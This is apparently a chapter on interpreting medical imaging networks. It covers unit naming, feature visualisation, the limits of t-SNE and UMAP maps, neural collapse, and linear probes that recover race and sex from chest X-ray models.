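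Many descriptions matched it. Some units responded to masses with spiculated (spiky) edges, several kinds of calcification, distorted tissue or dense breast tissue, although the training labels recorded only whether cancer was present. One unit responded to the chest muscle. Others had no clear connection with breast cancer, and some mixed masses with calcifications. The paper doesn't report what share of the units the specialists could name. Such a share would be hard to generalise because the team chose some of the units because their top patches mostly showed cancer.

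In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a deep network, ResNet-152, to classify mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many to annotate, so the team ranked them by influence, defined as a unit's highest activation in an image multiplied by its weight to the class in question. They took the 20 units that were most often influential for each class, 60 in all, and showed a radiologist and a medical physicist dozens of the patches that activated each unit most. At least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units (75%).

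Those 60 units make up less than 3% of the layer, but they fill between 59% and 76% of the places in lists of the eight most influential units for each test image. However, the 75% includes any unit that either specialist named, and the paper doesn't report how often the two agreed. The team also didn't include decoys, such as patches chosen at random, to find out how often a specialist would name a pattern that wasn't there. Influence is also a rough guide to what the network uses. The unit in the earlier example, with a weight of 3 to each of three classes, would rank high in influence without changing the probabilities.

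One DeepMiner example suggests that a unit's name can be incomplete. The network misclassified a benign mass as malignant, and the specialists had linked the most influential unit in that decision to calcified vessels, a benign finding. Wu and colleagues present this as a clue to the error. But it is odd for a detector of benign vessels to raise the malignant score, and perhaps the unit also responds to something suspicious that its top patches didn't show.

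As a broader check, Wu and colleagues compared the unit names with radiologists' written reports, scoring how similar the words were in meaning. The most influential unit's name scored 0.627 on average. They don't report the score for names paired with the wrong patients' reports, which could be nearly as high because names and reports share a small vocabulary.

In *Deep learning features encode interpretable morphologies within histological images*, Foroughi pour, White and colleagues make a similar case in pathology for features that networks extract from stained tissue slides. They also argue that these features can be interpreted without using a classifier.

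### How a convincing name can be wrong

The images that excite a unit most show only the top of its range. Suppose a network processes 10,000 mammogram patches, and one unit's activation is 10 for the 50 patches with spiculated edges, 6 for 1,000 patches where ordinary tissue overlaps, and 0 for the rest. The top nine images all show spiculated edges, so a radiologist would name the unit "spiculation". But the patches with overlapping tissue account for 6,000 of the total activation of 6,500, or 92%. Later layers receive these weaker activations too, so the name would be a poor guide to what the unit usually contributes.

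Units that respond to more than one kind of thing are hard to name even from the images that excite them most. Bau and colleagues show one unit in GoogLeNet that fired at both horses and dogs, and another that fired at white ellipsoids and jets. Such mixed units can be expected in a layer with more features than units, as the previous section explained. An observer who sees both kinds of image in the top nine can record both, but the version of Network Dissection that counts concepts keeps only the highest-scoring name for each unit.

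Different observers can also name the same images differently. The human description of one AlexNet unit was "windows", while Network Dissection's label was "chequered". For another unit, they were "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk". Each pair of names fits the top images about equally well, but "windows" and "chequered" lead to opposite predictions about whether the unit would respond to a photograph of a chessboard. Observers' expectations probably determine the name in many such cases. A radiologist who knows that the network detects cancer will look for signs of cancer, and a mammogram patch often contains something that could be mistaken for one. However, the survey forms first asked whether there was any recognisable phenomenon, and for 15 of the 60 DeepMiner units neither specialist named one.

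### Predicting a unit's response

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to a new image. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with more than 1,900 crowd workers and 767 units from nine networks. In each trial, a worker saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, and had to pick which of two new photographs excited it more. When the examples were photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images from feature visualisation helped less in every network where the team tried them.

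The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two of the networks, the team repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, performance fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it dropped almost to chance. With photographs as examples, performance fell further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy in the first version didn't reliably stay easy.

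The harder task would be unfair if a unit could respond to one thing at its highest activations and another just below them. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes it less likely that the unit responds to something different in the top images, though it doesn't rule out a gradual change like the one in the spiculation example.

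The participants were not specialists and the photographs were everyday ones, so a radiologist might do better with a mammography unit. Neither of the mammography studies asked its specialists to predict anything. Such a test is possible with the mammogram collection that both studies used, because it includes radiologists' keywords for each abnormality. To test the name "spiculation" over the unit's whole range, one could measure the unit's activation on all patches and calculate how well it separates the spiculated masses from the rest.

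Newer and larger networks did no better on the prediction task, which measures how well people understand a typical unit. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Zimmermann and colleagues found no difference large enough to matter in practice, and the most modern designs, including a vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet. This is compatible with Network Dissection, which ranked ResNet clearly above GoogLeNet, because Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts in a layer. That count can rise simply because a layer has more units, as it did when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768.

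### Whether synthetic images excite a network in the usual way

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) investigated why synthetic images help so little. They studied the output units of GoogLeNet because the correct names of these units are known. For example, the "cat" unit responds to cats. If a synthetic cat image shows how the network recognises cats, it should produce hidden-layer activations much like those a cat photograph produces.

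For each layer, they measured how similar the activations for a class's synthetic image were to those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled this similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if two cat photographs had a similarity of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.3, and a synthetic cat and a cat photograph 0.32, the rescaled value would be 0.1. The values stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to a real cat as an aeroplane was, and rose only in the last third.

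Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat needn't have realistic colours or edges. But the low values continued into the middle layers, which, on the standard account, detect complex patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one visualisation method. They recommend the comparison as a minimum check for any new method, but say that passing it wouldn't prove a method trustworthy. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show unrelated patterns while it classifies photographs almost as before, so an outside auditor cannot rely on the visualisations alone.

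Units with identical feature visualisations can also respond differently to other images, because a visualisation shows, at best, only the image where a unit's activation is highest or the one where it is lowest. Suppose one unit's activation equals the darkness d of a mole, from 0 to 1, while another unit's stays at 0 until d reaches 0.9 and then climbs to 1. Both activations are lowest on the palest mole and highest on the darkest, so the units' visualisations are identical. But for a mole with d = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is 0.

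Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version. Someone who knows only the two extreme images and their activations can predict a new image's activation to within half the range by guessing the midpoint. No other rule is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general, even if the activation is known only to rise with its inputs, as in the mole example. There is also no guaranteed way to tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Guarantees are possible under very restrictive assumptions, such as that the unit's activation is a linear function of a single input.

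The proof concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be far from it. Crowd workers do beat chance with synthetic images in the easy task, so these images carry some information about real units. The proof still means that a visualisation cannot be trusted without further evidence about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. Like Olah and colleagues before them, they also recommend always showing real images alongside the synthetic ones. They warn that real images are not a complete safeguard, since other researchers have found ways to manipulate which ones excite a unit most.

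Checking names through human predictions is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000 at crowd workers' rates. They published their responses, 76,000 of which passed every quality check, so that others could develop automatic measures of how understandable a unit is. Two obvious candidates for such a measure have already failed on these data, because units active in one compact spot were not reliably easier for people to understand, and neither were units that are rarely active. Programs that write names for sparse features, which a later section covers, need the same kind of check as names for single units.

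## Two-dimensional maps of the last hidden layer

Naming units one at a time does not show the layer as a whole, so many researchers draw a map in which each point represents one image's activation vector and its colour marks the diagnosis. Separate clusters of colour do not by themselves show that the network has learned the diseases.

Esteva and colleagues published such a map for their skin cancer network. They ran 932 biopsy-proven test photographs through the network, took the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer for each, and reduced them to two coordinates with a method called t-SNE. The photographs show 450 carcinomas of the epidermis (the outer layer of the skin), 257 seborrheic keratoses (benign growths), 167 moles and 58 melanomas. The team saw clusters of points from the same class, with melanomas in the centre, moles on the right, and seborrheic keratoses opposite the carcinomas.

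The network had trained on finer classes than the map shows, 757 in all. Amelanotic and acrolentiginous melanoma, for example, had separate labels in training but share a colour on the map. Training on the finer classes also improved accuracy. The network sorted images into three broad groups with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for a network trained on those groups directly. Esteva and colleagues give neither the t-SNE settings nor a numerical measure of how well the classes separate, so readers can judge the separation only by eye. In a separate validation test, the network often confused malignant and benign lesions of the mole type, which is hard to see on the map.

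Faust, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection*, mapped the last hidden layer of a network that sorts brain surgery specimens into 13 classes, including five kinds of tumour, normal brain tissue, blood and surgical material. They plotted 350 to 600 image tiles per class, all from the training set. They then compared each point with its 300 nearest neighbours on the map and removed points that lay apart from the rest of their class, so the classes look more separate on the published map than they are in the layer.

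Faust and colleagues also used the map for diagnosis. They added tiles from a new slide, redrew the map, and gave a tile a class only if at least 85% of its 25 nearest points belonged to that class. Only 4% of slides were misdiagnosed, compared with 16% when the team used the network's probabilities. Correct diagnoses also fell, from 84% to 68%, because the remaining slides got no single diagnosis. A simpler map, drawn with principal component analysis, gave correct diagnoses for only 13% of slides. The team had expected it to do worse because it lacks the exaggerated gaps that t-SNE puts between classes, and they consider those gaps an advantage.

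The exaggerated gaps between classes may well be an advantage for sorting slides, since the team measured the errors, but they misrepresent how far apart the classes lie in the layer.

### From 2,048 numbers to two

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most. An image's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the map. *Conventional Machine Learning versus Deep Learning* applies PCA to the 4,096-number vectors that a fine-tuned network produces for images of breast tissue. A PCA map leaves out all the other directions, so two points are never further apart on the map than in the layer, and clusters can look tighter than they are.

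PCA selects directions by variance, which is a poor guide to what the network uses. Suppose one unit outputs 3 for photographs that contain a ruler and 0 for the rest, and another outputs 0.3 for lesions with a rough texture and 0 for the rest. Each property is present in half the photographs, independently of the other. If the weights to the melanoma score are 1 and 10, a ruler and a rough texture each raise the score by 3. But the ruler accounts for 99% of the variance, so the map shows two distant groups, with and without rulers, and texture barely changes a point's position. In a layer with many such features, PCA might leave texture out altogether.

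t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, preserves neighbours instead of directions. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2008. To see how it works, take ten images in two clusters of five, with a squared distance of 1 between any two images in the same cluster and 9 between any two in different clusters. For each image i, t-SNE turns the distances d to the other images into probabilities that add up to 1:

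p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

The sum in the denominator runs over every image except i. With σ = 1, each of the four other images in i's cluster gets a probability of 0.244, and each of the five in the other cluster gets 0.0045.

The program chooses a separate σ for each image, using a setting called the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each image should have. It looks for the σ at which the entropy of the image's probabilities equals log₂ of the perplexity. If an image's probability were spread evenly over 30 others, the perplexity would be 30. In the example it is about 4.5. An image in a sparse region gets a larger σ than one in a crowd, so both end up with about the same number of effective neighbours. The program then averages the two directions, so that a pair of images has a single value:

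Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Here n is the number of images. On the map, where image i has position yᵢ, t-SNE calculates closeness with a different function:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

The sum covers all pairs of different images. This function comes from Student's t-distribution, whose heavy tails fall off with distance much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. The heavy tails are meant to prevent crowding, because a flat page has much less room than a 2,048-dimensional layer for points at a moderate distance from one another.

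The heavy tail also widens the gaps between clusters. In the example, P is e⁴, or about 54.6, times as large for two images in the same cluster as for two in different clusters. Suppose that on the map, images in the same cluster are 1 apart and images in different clusters are D apart. Matching the ratio then requires 1 + D² = 54.6 × 2, so D is about 10.4. In the layer, images in different clusters are only 3 times as far apart as images in the same cluster, and a bell curve of the same width on the map would have kept D at 3. A real map would match the ratio only approximately, because five points on a page can't all be equally far apart.

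Finally, t-SNE moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q:

KL = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

A pair of neighbours that the map has pulled apart (P = 0.1, Q = 0.01) adds 0.23 to the sum, while a pair that it has wrongly brought together (P = 0.01, Q = 0.1) contributes −0.02. The second error still has an indirect effect, because the Q values must add up to 1 and a larger Q for one pair leaves less for the others. Minimising the sum therefore mainly keeps neighbours together and puts little constraint on which clusters end up side by side. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum that depends on the starting positions, so two runs can produce different maps.

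UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), from 2018, is the other popular method. As van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) explain in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, UMAP first builds a graph that links each image to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and weights each link by how likely the two images are to be neighbours. It then places the points as if linked images attracted each other and unlinked ones repelled each other. The number of neighbours has much the same role as perplexity in t-SNE, but UMAP minimises a cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence.

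### The same map from strong and weak clusters

t-SNE does come with a guarantee. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari proved that a version of it shows clusters as clusters if the data meet two conditions, which Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) restate informally in *EmbedOR*. All distances within a cluster must be close to a single value, and all distances between clusters must be much larger. Saidi and colleagues know of no significant result of this kind for UMAP. Many data sets with clear clusters don't meet the conditions, and both methods sometimes miss clusters that exist or break a connected region into pieces.

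The guarantee covers only the step from the layer to the map. Someone looking at a map has to infer clusters in the layer from clusters on the page, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that this inference can fail.

They measure separation with the silhouette score. For one image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its cluster, and let b be its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Then

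s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole collection is the average over all images. It ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean tight clusters far apart, 0 means practically no separation, and negative values mean that the clusters overlap. In the ten-image example, a is 1 and b is 3, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

Now add 100 to every squared distance. The squared distance becomes 101 within a cluster and 109 between clusters, so a is 10.05, b is 10.44 and the silhouette score is 0.04. By this measure the clusters have almost disappeared. But the t-SNE solutions are exactly the same, because the added constant becomes a factor that cancels:

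exp(−(d²ᵢⱼ + 100) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−100 / 2σᵢ²)

The last factor appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Each σ gives the same entropy as before, so the program chooses the same σ for any given perplexity. P and the quantity that t-SNE minimises are therefore unchanged. On a map that matched the ratio exactly, the silhouette score would be 0.90 for both collections.

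Something similar to this shift could happen in a real layer. Suppose each image's activation vector gains a component of squared length 50 in a direction that no other image shares. The squared distance between any two images then increases by 50 + 50 = 100. Details unique to each image, such as its pattern of hairs and reflections, could have roughly this effect in a layer with many units. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such a constant may be useful for filtering out noise. The map then correctly shows that two groups exist, but it does not show how small the difference between them is compared with everything else that varies.

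They proved that for any collection with a defined silhouette score, and any fraction of that score, another collection has exactly that fraction of the score and exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to 0. From measurements of 2,638 blood cells, they constructed an impostor collection with far weaker clusters but practically the same map. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every cell still has the same nearest neighbours.

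The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all points are nearly the same distance apart. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any two maps t-SNE can produce, there are two sets of points that yield them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. With 200 almost equidistant points, changes of about 1% were enough to produce strikingly different maps. The points in many high-dimensional data sets are close to equidistant. Those in a trained network's last hidden layer may be less so, because training pushes the classes apart, but few papers report the distances needed to check.

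### One added point and distant outliers

A single extra point can also hide the clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-defined clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE map showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained on a PCA map.

A single added point can distort a t-SNE map because, in high-dimensional space, the average of many points that are all about 1 apart is only about 0.71 from each of them. That makes it the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. When this average is added to the data, it draws probability away from the pairs within each cluster, and t-SNE then keeps everything close to it. For a perplexity of 1, the team proved that one added point can make a collection with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable to t-SNE from one with a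 score of 0. People use much higher perplexities, and for those the evidence comes from experiments. In one, adding 220 chosen points to 2,225 news articles halved the map's silhouette score. A single added point affected UMAP less, though several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

These were deliberate attacks, and a medical collection may not contain any image so close to the average of the others. Outliers are a more ordinary concern. A corrupted file or a very rare tumour may have an activation vector far from all the rest, but t-SNE still places it close to something, because an image's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away its neighbours are. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, the gap around a single outlier cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, if the rest is at least one unit wide. In practice, the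 gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others.

Faust and colleagues recommend t-SNE for detecting anomalies, which seems to conflict with this. But their method counts a tile as anomalous when its neighbours on the map belong to a mixture of classes, so the tile doesn't have to lie far away. The reduction in errors came largely from tumour types missing from the training set, and many of their tiles landed between the clusters. The method would treat a strange tile as typical if t-SNE placed it at the edge of a single class.

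PCA has other faults, and even a better method than t-SNE would face the basic difficulty that two dimensions are too few to preserve most patterns of neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) considers maps that only have to place neighbours within some distance of each other and non-neighbours further apart. For nearly every possible pattern of neighbours among n points, such a map needs at least about n/15 dimensions if it uses ordinary straight-line distances, or about 60 for 932 photographs.

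Most of those patterns are unrealistic, because in them each image has about half of the others as neighbours. If each image has only a few neighbours, far fewer dimensions are enough, but for nearly all such patterns the number needed still grows with the size of the collection. Pronounced clusters don't generally remove the problem. Two photographs side by side on a map therefore aren't necessarily close in the layer. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for t-SNE, which concerns whole clusters, whereas Snoeck and colleagues study the neighbours of individual points.

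### From clusters to "the network has learned the diseases"

The usual inference from a map is that the classes form clusters, so the network has learned the diseases. It depends on three assumptions:

- The clusters on the map also exist in the layer.
- Training would not have produced the clusters regardless of what the labels stood for.
- The property that separates the clusters is the disease.

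The first assumption is often roughly right. If points of one colour gather in one place across several maps, the layer probably contains some difference between that class and the others. But the maps can't establish the size of that difference, as the shift example shows.

The second is complicated by a finding called neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They continued training well after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The variation within each class shrank towards zero, so all training images of a class had nearly the same last-layer activation vector. Measured from the overall average, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal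 angles to one another, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C classes. For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, as it is between the ear, fur and whisker directions in the earlier example. The network's decision amounted to choosing the class whose average was nearest to the image's activation vector.

More recent theory supports this. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that wide networks exhibit neural collapse when training penalises large weights. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a proof that collapse is the best possible arrangement for certain deep networks, including transformers.

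Training on labels therefore pushes a network to cluster images by label, whatever the labels mean. A network trained on hospital names instead of diagnoses would tend to cluster its training images by hospital. A network with enough weights to memorise its training set could even form clusters for arbitrary labels. Faust and colleagues mapped training tiles after removing the stray ones, so separate clusters were almost certain to appear.

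Test photographs, like those on the skin cancer map, are better evidence, because the network can't have memorised them. But the map adds little to the network's AUCs. The output layer calculates its scores from the same 2,048 numbers the map is made from, so AUCs above 0.91 had already shown that those numbers separate malignant from benign lesions in new images.

The relative positions of the clusters could be more informative. If collapse were complete, all 757 class averages in the skin cancer network would be equally far apart, and amelanotic melanoma would be no closer to acrolentiginous melanoma than to an ordinary mole. If test images from several finer melanoma classes still gather in one place, the network may have learned a feature that melanomas share, since training on the labels doesn't reward grouping those classes. The published colours don't distinguish the finer classes,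 so the map can't show whether they gather this way.

Faust and colleagues interpret the positions of their clusters, noting that gliomas, which grow from the brain's own cells, lie closest to normal brain tissue among the tumours, and that tumours whose cells hold together lie near one another. The arrangement recurred in independent rounds of sampling and training, so it probably didn't arise by chance in one map. It could still reflect a simple visual similarity, such as cell density, which the team considers a likely basis for the map's main division.

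The third assumption matters most to a clinic, and a map offers almost no support for it. Suppose that in some collection every melanoma has a ragged border and was photographed beside a ruler, while no mole has either. One network detects only the rulers and another detects only the ragged borders. Both could produce the activation vector (1, 0) for every melanoma and (0, 1) for every mole, in which case their maps would be identical. Esteva and colleagues took their test images from several collections, including those of Stanford Hospital and the University of Edinburgh, but the colours on their map show only the disease. The map also includes sample photographs from various points, but judging what a cluster has in common from a few samples has the same weakness as naming a unit from its top images.

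*Development of an artificial intelligence-based method* describes a network that grades a heart valve disease in dogs from chest X-rays. On both t-SNE and UMAP maps, the dogs with the middle grade lie between the milder and the more severe cases. The paper presents this as confirmation that the features are connected with severity and that confounders from the way the X-rays were taken do not dominate. The order is some evidence for this, particularly since the grades didn't come from the X-rays. However, any confounder that increases with severity would produce the same order. If the sickest dogs were harder to position for an X-ray, for instance, a network that detected posture would also put the middle grade in the middle. Colouring the map by posture or by X-ray machine would test this more directly, and some maps of medical models do group images by hospital.

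A layer may encode a property even when the map shows no clusters for it. In the ruler example, PCA can hide a texture that affects the score as much as the ruler does. t-SNE can also hide a property that hardly changes which images are neighbours. A probe trained on all 2,048 numbers may still decode such a property.

### Numbers to report beside a map

The most useful addition is the silhouette score in the full layer, calculated from the original activation vectors and not from positions on the map. Applied to the ten-image example, some common measures detect the added 100 and others miss it:

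| Measure | Original distances | 100 added to every squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score in the layer | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Four nearest neighbours from the same cluster | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Neighbour probability within the cluster | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Features can contain information about the class even when the silhouette score is low. In the shifted example, a linear classifier could still separate the two clusters perfectly along the line between their centres. Reporting a simple classifier's accuracy on held-out images alongside the silhouette score is therefore useful, since accuracy measures whether the classes differ and the silhouette score measures how large the difference is compared with the variation within them. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance.

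Neighbour agreement can mean two things. The first is how many of an image's nearest points on the map are also among its nearest in the layer. If only 4 of its 10 nearest points on the map are among its 10 nearest in the layer, the photographs beside it on the map are a poor guide to which images are close to it in the layer. The second, often called the neighbourhood hit, is the share of neighbours that have the same diagnosis. It needs a separate figure for each class, because an overall average for the skin cancer map would mostly reflect the carcinomas. If the points on that map were placed at random, 48% of a carcinoma's neighbours would still be carcinomas, but only 6% of a melanoma's neighbours would be melanomas.

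Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose checking the neighbour links before drawing any map. They define precision as the share of an image's total link weight that goes to images with the same label, and recall as the share of images with the same label that it links to. If both are low, the method has no basis for placing the class in one cluster. If both are high and the map still shows no cluster, the placement of the points is at fault. These measures are better for diagnosing problems in how the map is drawn than for measuring separation, because the shift leaves every t-SNE link unchanged.

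Making several maps with different settings and random starting positions can show which clusters depend on those choices. Published rules for choosing the perplexity sometimes contradict each other, as van der Hoorn and colleagues note, so no standard value makes a single map trustworthy. Some programs pick the settings that give the highest silhouette score on the map, but a researcher who does this and then presents the clusters as a finding has selected for that result. Agreement between runs is also limited evidence, since a hundred t-SNE maps of the shifted example could all show the same two clusters.

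*Learning deep features for dead and living breast cancer cell classification* shows one t-SNE map twice, coloured first by the true state of each cell and then by the network's prediction. Comparing the two versions shows whether the errors lie at the border between two clusters or deep inside the wrong one. Drawing the same map, with the same scores, for the network before fine-tuning also helps. If moles and melanomas already separate in a network trained only on everyday photographs, training on skin images did not create the separation.

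Activations do not always form distinct clusters. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, looked for distinct groups of activations in a network that decodes radio signals. Their measures of cluster quality were close to zero, and nearly all the samples fell into one large group. The UMAP maps showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. Disease severity may be just as gradual in a medical network, and colouring such a band by three or four grades could easily make it look like separate clusters.

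## Reading patient and hospital attributes from hidden layers

A layer may contain information about a property even when a map of the layer shows no clusters for it. Researchers who suspect that a network has picked up a patient's sex or race, or the hospital an image came from, therefore often train a probe. Probes have recovered all three from medical models that nobody trained to recognise them, but it is much harder to find out whether a diagnosis depends on these attributes.

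### Training a probe and checking its score

Suppose a network detects disease in chest X-rays, and a researcher wants to know whether its last hidden layer contains the patient's sex. The researcher freezes the network, runs the X-rays through it and stores each activation vector h together with the sex in the patient's record. A new output layer, the probe, then estimates the sex from h:

p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + c))

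Here v·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight in the probe's weights v, and c is a constant. If the layer had two units with activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1 would make v·h equal to 2. Adding a constant of −1 would give 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts only v and c, and the researcher measures the probe's AUC on patients not used in training.

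An AUC well above 0.5 shows that sex is decodable, but researchers need several comparisons before they can conclude anything from it about the disease network. One comparison uses shuffled labels. A linear probe on a layer with 1,024 units can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 images, barring coincidental alignments among their activations, so a perfect score on its training images may mean nothing. To check the score on new images, the researcher can give each patient a random label, use it for all of that patient's images and retrain the probe. The AUC on new images should then fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above 0.5, the same patients are probably in both the training and test sets, and the probe is recognising them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites a finding that such leaks can inflate performance estimates in pathology by up to 41%.

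The probe's complexity also matters, because a complex enough probe could predict the patient's sex from almost any layer. Using a linear probe limits this risk.

Even a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network, because a layer with random weights still preserves much of the information in the image. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how well it does without training. This comparison changed the interpretation of a well-known result about race.

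### Race and sex in chest X-ray models

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could recognise a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. Expert radiologists can't do this, or at least aren't trained to, and the features responsible were still unknown a year later. The team also used a probe to recover race from a network trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues described this work and asked whether a probe can support that conclusion.

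They used two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with more than 310,000 scans from about 86,000 patients, and kept each patient's scans in a single subset. Their main network, a DenseNet-121, detects 14 conditions and has 1,024 units in its last hidden layer. They trained the same kind of race probe on four versions of it, with these AUCs on CheXpert:

| What the frozen layers had trained on | White | Asian | Black |
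|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays, yet the probe recovered race from it about as well as from the disease model. Training on disease labels therefore added almost nothing beyond what a general-purpose image network provides, and random weights alone accounted for much of the score. The results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for all three trained networks.

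These comparisons undermine the idea that the network learned to recognise race in order to detect disease. They don't show that it ignores race, because a network can use information that it didn't learn for that purpose. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. It should detect any attribute that the network uses, but also many that it doesn't. The claim about sensitivity is most plausible for the last hidden layer, because the disease score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a linear probe can usually detect an attribute that regularly shifts the score. In earlier layers, a linear probe could miss information that later layers extract.

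The team then trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUCs for disease stayed within about 0.01 of the original model's, so learning to recognise race did not help it detect disease. Its AUCs averaged about 0.17 higher for race and about 0.07 higher for sex than those of the probes on the disease model. The X-rays evidently contain far more information about race than a linear probe can extract from the disease model's last layer.

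Glocker and colleagues also plotted 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group, using PCA and t-SNE. In the disease model, the first principal component separated patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from those with no finding, and younger patients tended to fall on the "no finding" side. Colouring the points by sex or race showed no obvious pattern, although the probes had decoded both. In the jointly trained network, the first component mainly reflected sex, patients separated best by disease along the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth.

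If sex lies along a direction at right angles to the one that determines the disease score, changing the sex component leaves the score unchanged. The team tentatively concluded that the attributes and the disease were largely unrelated at the output. The evidence is that sex and disease mostly occupied different principal components. The angle between those components adds no support, because principal components are at right angles whatever the data. The evidence also comes from a different network from the one under suspicion.

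The disease model's pleural effusion scores were shifted slightly but visibly for Black patients, and statistical tests supported the difference. On a CheXpert test set balanced for age and disease rates, the model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients. A similar disparity for "no finding" disappeared after balancing. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model uses race, but they couldn't rule it out. The remaining gap might also come from less accurate labels for one group, which balancing a test set cannot correct.

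Testing whether stronger encoding goes with less equal treatment requires comparing many networks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, attributes, training methods, settings and random starts. For each model, they measured a probe's AUC and a fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to harm patients. For "no finding", that error is calling an ill patient healthy. If a model makes this error for 40% of ill patients in one age group and 10% in another, the gap is 30 points, about as large as the biggest age gaps they found.

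When an attribute was easier to decode from a model, the model's gap tended to be larger. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting effusions and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations are better evidence that models use the attributes than a single probe score is, but Yang and colleagues caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Perhaps some training settings increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other.

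Training methods that counter such shortcuts provide evidence closer to that of an experiment. One trains the network to stop a second classifier from recovering the attribute from its hidden layer, and another reweights the training images by group. Both could close a 20-point gap between age groups in detecting enlarged hearts while keeping a similar AUC. However, these methods retrain the whole network, so they change more than the encoding.

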